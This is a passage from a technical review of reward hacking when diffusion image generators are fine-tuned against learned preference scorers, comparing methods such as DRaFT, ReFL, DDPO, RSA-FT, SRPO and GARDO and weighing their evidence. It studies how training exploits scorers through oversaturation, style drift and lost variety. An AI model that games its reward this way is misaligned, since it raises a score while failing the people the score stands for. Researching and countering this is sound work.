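The constant $Z$ cancels. PRDP generates several pictures for each prompt. It then uses the probabilities of the denoising steps that produced each picture to adjust the weights and bring the two sides of this equation closer together.

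| Training against the aesthetic predictor | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, $\beta=0.1$ | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, $\beta=1$ | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, $\beta=10$ | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

The code averages the log-probabilities over the denoising steps instead of adding them, so these values of $\beta$ are not comparable with those in the earlier oil painting example.

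With the weakest penalty, PRDP collapsed in the same way as DDPO. With the strongest, it raised the aesthetic score by almost two points without lowering either held-out score. Both held-out scores fell under DDPO, which fits the visible loss of prompt agreement. At $\beta=1$, PickScore was higher than before training and HPSv2 was lower, so a researcher who checked only one of them could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which it was.

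Images therefore become less varied and match their prompts less closely with DDPO as well as with DRaFT, as expected if these changes result from the objective and what it leaves out. A strong enough penalty prevents the loss of prompt agreement even at a much higher aesthetic score.

Another experiment suggests that the painterly drift can also occur without gradients. *PRDP* reports training on the same weighted mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor that Clark and colleagues used for their largest run. Before training, photograph prompts had the highest combined score of HPSv2's four test categories, at 2.984. Afterwards they had the lowest, at 3.214, while the other three scored between 3.264 and 3.296. Photograph prompts dropped in the ranking in the same way when DRaFT-LV was used to train against HPSv2. Here too, however, they may leave less room for a high score.

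Skin tone provides another comparison. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiment on starting noise, ImageReward's gradient had turned most Black subjects into ones classified as White. Zhang and colleagues trained against ImageReward without its gradient and measured how evenly the generator's pictures covered four skin-tone categories:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4}\left(f_a-\tfrac14\right)^2},$$

where $f_a$ is the share of pictures in category $a$. The measure is 0 for an even spread and 0.87 if every picture falls into one category. It rose from 0.567 to 0.659, so the pictures became less varied in skin tone. This agrees with the experiment on starting noise, although the figure does not show which skin tones became more common.

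### Are gradient methods more prone to reward hacking?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the scorer's gradient. Their evidence is that people preferred the pictures from their own policy-gradient method. The table gives their results on DiffusionDB prompts. The reward-weighted method generates pictures with the original generator and gives the high-scoring ones more weight in training. The table omits RAFT because its training diverged.

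| Method | Uses the scorer's gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human ranking | Also trained on web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – | – |
| ReFL | yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 | yes |
| DRaFT-LV | yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 | no |
| Reward-weighted | no | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 | yes |
| Policy gradient | no | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 | yes |

ReFL's ImageReward score rose about 1.7 times as much as the policy-gradient method's, so its pictures may look worse because training raised the score more. An earlier ReFL checkpoint with a score near 0.845 would give a fairer comparison with the policy-gradient method.

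The best evidence for the claim is that people preferred the policy-gradient pictures to DRaFT's, although the two methods reached almost the same ImageReward score. However, the policy-gradient training also included the original denoising objective on 12 million web images, while the DRaFT training did not. That objective keeps the generator closer to ordinary pictures. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from their method, the pictures became grainy and less realistic, even though the method uses no scorer gradient.

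The aesthetic score is also a weaker held-out check because the aesthetic predictor had selected the web images used for training. Every method trained on these images raised the score, while DRaFT lowered it. Some of the gain could therefore come from imitating pictures that the predictor already rated highly, and DRaFT's score may have fallen partly because it wasn't trained on them.

The human ranking compares DRaFT with ReFL only indirectly, because the raters compared each method's pictures with those from the policy-gradient method. The raters are a better check than another scorer, but their instructions drew on ImageReward's annotation guidelines, so they judged by criteria close to those behind the training reward.

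Training with gradients was not much faster in this comparison. The policy-gradient method converged in about 1,000 steps, or about 2 million images, compared with DRaFT's 1.5 million. That gap is far smaller than the 200-fold difference in speed that Clark and colleagues found on animal prompts with the aesthetic predictor, so a large enough policy-gradient run can have a comparable chance to exploit the scorer.

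Policy-gradient training can also appear to resist reward hacking when it has only failed to raise the score. In *PRDP*, DDPO could not reliably raise HPSv2 when trained on about 100,000 prompts. The proposed explanation is that DDPO normally compares each picture's score with the average for the same prompt, but with so many prompts it saw each one only about five times. Zhang and colleagues also didn't use per-prompt averages, yet their method trained successfully on 1.5 million prompts. They used larger batches and the extra web images, either of which might have stabilised training.

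A proper test of the claim would train the same generator with DRaFT and with a policy-gradient method, using the same penalty and the same additional images. Human raters would then compare checkpoints with equal training scores. If the DRaFT pictures looked worse at every score, access to the gradient would be a likely cause. The raters would also need to judge colour, texture and prompt agreement separately, because the gradient might make fine texture worse while leaving the other changes much the same.

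## What happens when the scorer's gradient is corrected

Researchers have corrected the scorer's gradient, or limited its effect, using several methods. Each method also tests what caused the changes in the images. For example, if a method removes only fragile pixel patterns and the colours stay just as strong, the patterns probably did not cause the strong colours.

### Training on the worst score nearby

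Kim and Sim treat reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack, in which the generator finds small image changes that raise the score without improving the picture. Their hypothesis is that a scorer predicts human preference best where small changes to an image barely affect its score. They call the opposite condition reward sharpness and define it as

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big],$$

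where $\rho$ limits the size of the change $\epsilon$. Instead of searching for the worst change, they take one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

$$S\approx\mathbb{E}_x\left[r(x)-r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\|\nabla_x r\|}\right)\right].$$

For small $\rho$, the drop in score is about $\rho\,\|\nabla_x r\|$, so sharpness mostly measures how steep the score is. A broad preference for colour would count as sharp if it were steep enough, just as a narrow defect would.

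In an HPSv2 training run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two held-out scores, PickScore and ImageReward, tended to be lower when the images were sharper. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward.

These correlations are strong, but they don't show that sharpness caused the lower scores. If sharpness rises steadily during training while PickScore falls, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. Comparing several runs at the same training step would remove this problem. Kim and Sim also preferred the one-step version of the measure because it correlated best with held-out performance, so the reported correlations are probably somewhat stronger than they would be on new data.

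Their remedy, RSA-FT (reward sharpness-aware fine-tuning), trains the generator on the lowest score in an image's neighbourhood:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta).$$

Using the lowest score in each image's neighbourhood should remove narrow defects and leave a broad colour preference as strong as before, as averaging the score over small random changes does. If a faint pixel pattern adds a spike only 0.01 units wide and $\rho=0.02$, every neighbourhood that includes the spike also includes images outside it, so the spike doesn't raise the lowest score. If the score rises steadily with saturation, the lowest score is always at 0.02 units less saturation, so the slope stays the same.

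The one-step version has the same limit. To first order, the gradient at the shifted image is

$$\nabla_x r-\rho\,\frac{H\,\nabla_x r}{\|\nabla_x r\|},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes from place to place. Along a straight slope $H$ is zero, and the correction does nothing.

RSA-FT applies the same idea to the generator's weights. Each update first calculates the small weight change $\epsilon_\theta$ that would lower the score fastest, along with the corresponding image change $\delta$. It then calculates the training gradient with both in place, so the objective is

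$$\mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\Big[r\big(\text{sample}(\theta+\epsilon_\theta,c,x_T)+\delta,\;c\big)\Big].$$

Kim and Sim tried limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for each change and found 0.01 best for both. If 0.01 is the length of the change across all 786,432 colour values of a 512-pixel image, the average change is about 0.00001 per value. One step of an 8-bit colour channel is about 0.004, roughly 350 times as much. Unless the software rescales the change, the image part of RSA-FT could affect only extremely narrow features, too small to see.

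### Fewer defects or better training?

RSA-FT raised the held-out scores in every comparison Kim and Sim report on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gains were largest for AlignProp on the HPD prompts, the test prompts for HPSv2. There, adding RSA-FT raised the HPSv2.1 score from 24.93 to 32.02 and PickScore from 20.21 to 21.53.

The rise in HPSv2.1 is surprising if RSA-FT works mainly by blocking ways to exploit HPSv2, because that should make the training score harder to raise. Ordinary AlignProp had barely raised the score from the generator's 23.57 before fine-tuning, so RSA-FT may have helped AlignProp to train at all. Kim and Sim kept each method's original number of updates and did not tune the baselines, so AlignProp may have been poorly set up for this task.

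One way to separate the two effects is to divide the gain in PickScore by the gain in HPSv2.1. The table shows this ratio for the HPD prompts, with both gains measured from the original generator.

| Method | HPSv2.1 gain | PickScore gain | PickScore gain per HPSv2.1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp | 1.36 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 8.45 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| DRaFT-LV | 3.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
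| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 4.71 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| ReFL | 11.38 | 1.41 | 0.12 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 12.24 | 1.58 | 0.13 |
| DRTune | 11.36 | 1.36 | 0.12 |
| DRTune with RSA-FT | 12.00 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

Without RSA-FT, ReFL and DRTune gained about 0.12 PickScore points per HPSv2.1 point, and adding it hardly changed that ratio. RSA-FT raised AlignProp to the same ratio and DRaFT-LV part of the way there. If narrow defects had accounted for much of the HPSv2.1 gain under ReFL and DRTune, removing them should have raised the ratio for those methods too. It seems more likely that RSA-FT fixed runs that were training badly, although PickScore may miss defects that it shares with HPSv2.

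Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The text gives DRTune with RSA-FT an ImageReward score of 0.903 on the HPD prompts, but the table gives 1.452. The higher figure is hard to believe without confirmation, because it would be an increase of 0.61 over ordinary DRTune, while PickScore rose by only 0.01. For Stable Diffusion 3, the HPSv2.1 and ImageReward improvements in the table repeat those for Stable Diffusion XL and do not match the scores beside them. For example, with ReFL on the HPD prompts, HPSv2.1 rose from 31.22 to 31.43, but the table lists the increase as 1.45 instead of 0.21. The improvements on this newer generator are therefore much smaller than the table shows.

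Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images from generators trained with and without RSA-FT. Participants preferred the RSA-FT images in 57% to 65% of comparisons for visual quality and in 57% to 68% for agreement with the prompt. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study was too small for firm conclusions. It covered Stable Diffusion XL and 3 with ReFL and DRTune, so it did not test whether people see the large AlignProp gain.

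None of these scores isolates saturation, and the participants judged overall visual quality, so the results don't show whether RSA-FT reduced saturation. Kim and Sim describe images that look more natural, with fewer malformed bodies and less distorted text. If HPSv2 scores rise with saturation over a wide range, RSA-FT could even increase saturation, because it raised HPSv2.1 scores in every comparison. Comparing the average saturation of images made with and without RSA-FT, at equal HPSv2.1 scores, would settle this.

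### When a nearby image has a different gradient

An unsuccessful variant of DRaFT-LV provides separate evidence that scorers are sharp. Training became unstable when Clark and colleagues reused a finished image's pixel gradient for its re-denoised copies. Reuse assumes that

$$\nabla_x r(x_0)\approx\nabla_x r(\hat x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the finished image and $\hat x_0$ the copy. The difference between the two sides is about $H(\hat x_0-x_0)$. A straight slope towards richer colour would give both images the same gradient, so if a changing gradient caused the failure, much of that gradient must come from features that vary over very short distances. Clark and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. Measuring the angle between the two gradients would test it directly.

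Ordinary DRaFT-LV already smooths the gradient a little, because it sums the gradients of the finished image and two slightly different copies. Training with it against HPSv2 still moved photograph prompts from the highest-scoring category to the lowest. If a painterly drift caused that fall, the drift survived this averaging, as it would if the scorer broadly favoured painterly images. However, three images may be too few to cancel most of the variation between neighbouring gradients.

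### Subtracting an unwanted description

Shen and colleagues' SRPO (semantic relative preference optimisation), which builds on Direct-Align's image recovery, corrects the gradient by subtraction. It scores each image under two versions of the prompt, one with words for a wanted quality, such as realism, and one with words for an unwanted quality, and trains the generator to increase the difference between the two scores.

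HPSv2 and PickScore multiply an image embedding $e(x)$ by a text embedding. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the text embeddings for the wanted and unwanted descriptions, and write each as a common part $C_0$ plus a part of its own:

$$C_1=C_0+d_1,\qquad C_2=C_0+d_2.$$

The difference between the scores is then

$$e(x)\cdot C_1-e(x)\cdot C_2=e(x)\cdot(d_1-d_2),$$

and $C_0$ cancels. If a reddish tint raises the score by the same amount under both descriptions, the generator no longer gains anything from adding it. This holds whether the response to red is a defect or something that raters liked in moderation.

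SRPO cancels a feature's effect on the score exactly only if that effect is the same under both descriptions. Suppose extra saturation raises the score by 0.2 when the prompt asks for a realistic photograph and by 0.3 when it asks for computer graphics. The photograph score minus the graphics score then falls by 0.1, so training reduces saturation. SRPO can therefore replace one preference with another as well as remove a bias, so less colour after SRPO would not show that the original preference for colour was a defect.

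The subtraction also removes useful information. Both descriptions contain the original prompt, so part of the reward for matching it cancels. Shen and colleagues suggest an alternative that combines the two embeddings as

$$(1-k)\,C_2+k\,C_1=C_0+(1-k)\,d_2+k\,d_1.$$

This keeps $C_0$ at full strength, including the prompt and any bias it carries, while a large $k$ exaggerates the difference between the descriptions.

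In the main version of SRPO, the two scores come from different noise levels. The scorer rates an image recovered by removing noise against the wanted description, and an image recovered by running the process the other way against the unwanted one. The network's noise prediction enters the two calculations with opposite signs, so raising both scores has opposite effects on the network and produces the subtraction. The part common to both scores cancels only approximately, because the scorer rates two slightly different images. Subtracting the two scores of a single image gave slightly less realism and texture, but Shen and colleagues considered the results competitive.

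### Realism improved while the score stayed the same

Human ratings of FLUX.1-dev show by far the largest improvement from any of these remedies. The table gives the percentage of images that annotators rated excellent, three automatic scores and the training time. All the trained generators used HPSv2.1. GenEval, which has a maximum of 1, checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position.

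| Training | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Overall | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | GenEval | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 0.289 | 22.671 | 0.678 | – |
| ReFL | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 0.298 | 22.975 | 0.656 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 0.296 | 22.932 | 0.636 | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 0.297 | 22.803 | 0.585 | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 0.294 | 23.030 | 0.668 | 16 |
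| SRPO | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 0.289 | 23.040 | 0.665 | 5.3 |

SRPO raised the share of images with excellent realism from 8.2% to 38.9%, but the HPSv2.1 score for the ordinary prompt did not change. HPSv2.1 may barely reward the realism that annotators valued, which would make realism a neglected property. Alternatively, SRPO may also have removed features that HPSv2.1 had rewarded, such as strong colour, cancelling the gain from realism. That would fit an inflated feature or a broad defect. Matching the colour of SRPO's images to the originals and scoring them again would help distinguish these explanations.

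The improvement was not specific to the annotators. SRPO also had the highest PickScore in the comparison, although it was the only method that left its training scorer's ordinary score unchanged.

SRPO also followed prompts better than DRaFT-LV, whose GenEval score fell to 0.636. But Direct-Align alone scored slightly higher than SRPO, so the subtraction does not seem to explain the difference, which could come from Direct-Align or from the shorter training. SRPO used about a third as much computing time as Direct-Align or ReFL. Shen and colleagues ran their own implementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV.

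The realism percentages may exaggerate the improvement. Annotators had to lower a rating for each fault they noticed "compared to other images". A FLUX picture with slightly waxy skin might have seemed excellent by itself but not beside an SRPO version with visible pores. The faults listed in the annotators' instructions, such as oversaturated colours and simple textures, were also the ones SRPO aimed to remove.

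Shen and colleagues added words about realism to 200 photograph prompts for unmodified FLUX, but SRPO still produced better images from the plain prompts. Training on real photographs instead of generated pictures further improved realism, so the source of the training images matters as well as the scorer.

### What remains after subtraction

The subtraction also improved realism and detail when PickScore or plain CLIP replaced HPSv2.1, though the improvement with CLIP was limited. CLIP should have learned what "realistic" means from its training captions, but it was not trained on people's choices between images. PickScore and HPSv2.1 therefore seem to contain useful information about realism that ordinary training against them does not use.

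Descriptions using words that appeared often in the scorer's training prompts, such as "painting", gave the best control over style, and words about brightness could make the images lighter or darker. "Cyberpunk" was rare in those prompts, and training with it produced grid-like artefacts. The subtraction may have removed most of the scorer's general information about images and left a difference that meant little. The grid looks like a scorer defect, so subtraction can expose such defects as well as remove them.

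Oversaturation returned when Shen and colleagues removed either SRPO's training of early denoising steps or its reduced weight on late ones. The large gain in realism therefore depended on more than the subtraction, even though Direct-Align alone had lowered realism.

Aesthetic Predictor 2.5 takes no text input, so it cannot compare two descriptions. Shen and colleagues instead scored a generated image and a slightly noisy copy of it, and used the copy's score as the penalty. They report that this reduced reward hacking and show sample images as evidence.

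This variant should do the opposite of smoothing. If a score consists of a steady slope and a small ripple, subtracting the noisy score cancels the slope and keeps most of the ripple:

$$r(u)-\bar r(u)=a\left(1-e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\right)\sin(ku).$$

As before, $\bar r$ is the average score after adding noise of size $\sigma$, and $a$ and $k$ set the height and frequency of the ripple. If narrow defects had caused most of the hacking, the hacking should have persisted after this subtraction. The reported improvement therefore suggests a broad cause, such as consistently higher scores for a certain look. A real scorer is more complicated than this model, though, and its response to noise could also reward fine detail.

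### Limiting how far the generator moves

Other remedies keep the scorer's gradient as it is and limit how much it changes the generator. They can bring an inflated predictive feature back to a level people like, but they only reduce the damage from a defect.

In Clark and colleagues' HPSv2 runs, reducing the adapter's strength preserved the PickScore gains better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. It also takes less compute than tuning the penalty, because one trained adapter can be used at any strength, whereas each penalty setting requires a separate training run.

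One possible reason a weaker adapter beats an earlier checkpoint is that colour changes faster than composition. Suppose colour strength reaches 6 units after 1,000 updates and then stays there, while composition improves steadily and reaches 6 units after 10,000. Stopping after 5,000 updates leaves colour at 6 and composition at 3. Running the final adapter at half strength gives about 3 for both. If people like colour best at 3, the weaker adapter fixes the colour and keeps about as much of the composition improvement as the earlier checkpoint.

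These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a practical test. If people's ratings rise and then fall as the adapter's strength goes from 0 to 1, the adapter adds something they like in moderation. If the ratings fall from the start, defects or neglected properties probably outweigh anything people like. Clark and colleagues chose a strength of 0.75 for their mixed-scorer samples to reduce overfitting, and did not present it as the point where human ratings peak.

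### Does a KL penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that a KL penalty mainly slowed training. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and compared runs with and without the penalty. Runs that reached similar scores showed similar kinds of hacking. With preference scorers, the images converged on recurring styles, colours and visual templates.

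This is the expected result of a misdirected scorer. The penalty limits how much more common high-scoring images become, but it does not change which images score highest. If garish pictures score highest, a weaker penalty or longer training will make them more common.

The evidence is qualitative, and *PRDP*'s results with the aesthetic predictor are somewhat more favourable to KL penalties. With the strongest penalty, both held-out scores were intact at an aesthetic score of 7.45, whereas Lee and colleagues' DRaFT generator had already lost much of its variety and prompt agreement at 7.22. The methods and generators differed, but the comparison suggests that two generators with similar aesthetic scores can differ considerably in how much they have degraded.

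Liang and colleagues also trained without guidance, partly because guidance often causes oversaturated colours. Certain colours still recurred with preference scorers, so guidance cannot be the only reason that fine-tuned images drift towards a particular palette.

Adding a second reward also delayed hacking. Training on GenEval alone produced pictures with the right objects but simplified or missing backgrounds, which GenEval does not reward. Adding HPSv2.1 produced richer scenes. However, when Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 300 iterations, it scored 0.639 on GenEval with GenEval as the only reward and 0.499 with GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together. Some of the improvement in the backgrounds may therefore have come from optimising GenEval less. They found that shortcuts could still dominate after long training with several rewards, and they recommend stopping early.

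### Penalising only the suspicious images

The method in *GARDO* applies the KL penalty only to images whose training score looks too high. It compares each image with the rest of its batch on the training scorer $\tilde R$ and on $K$ other scorers $\hat R_k$, and calculates

$$U(x)=w\big(\tilde R(x)\big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}w\big(\hat R_k(x)\big),$$

where $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats. The two other scorers are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of its batch on the training scorer but only 50% on the others gets a value of 0.45 and is a likely target for the penalty. In practice, the penalty affected about 10% of the images.

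The main experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, another policy-gradient method. One reward was the accuracy of the text in the image, with a maximum of 1. PickScore and HPSv3 are the better held-out checks here because GARDO already uses the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward to choose which images to penalise.

| Training for written text | Steps | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
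|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO with a penalty on all images | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

GARDO reached nearly the same text accuracy as unpenalized GRPO and kept both held-out scores close to their original values, so a selective penalty can do more than slow training. But the held-out scores slipped again after 1,400 steps, and with GenEval as the reward, HPSv3 fell to 9.27 after 2,000 steps. GARDO may also delay some of the damage.

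The row with a penalty on all images also includes a change to how GRPO compares scores. GRPO normally divides the score differences between images of the same prompt by their standard deviation, which turns tiny differences into strong training signals when the images score almost the same. Removing this division without adding a penalty raised PickScore from 21.82 to 22.05 and lowered text accuracy by only 0.01. Some of the original damage therefore came from exaggerating small and possibly meaningless score differences.

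These experiments show that a selective penalty can protect properties the reward does not measure, such as how the rest of the picture looks when the reward is for legible text. They are less informative about strong colour under an aesthetic scorer. If an oversaturated image beats 95% of its batch on HPSv2 and 90% on the other scorers, the difference is only 0.05, and the image will probably escape the penalty. GARDO should therefore be better at catching a defect in one scorer than an exaggerated feature that several scorers reward.

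GARDO uses a separate diversity term to preserve variety. For each image that scores above average, the term multiplies the training signal by the image's distance from the most similar image made from the same prompt, so unusual images count for more. With GenEval as the reward, training with only the selective penalty reached a GenEval score of 0.95 but reduced diversity from the original 21.84 to 19.98. Adding the diversity term raised diversity to 24.95 without lowering the GenEval score, as expected if variety is lost because the objective rates each image separately.
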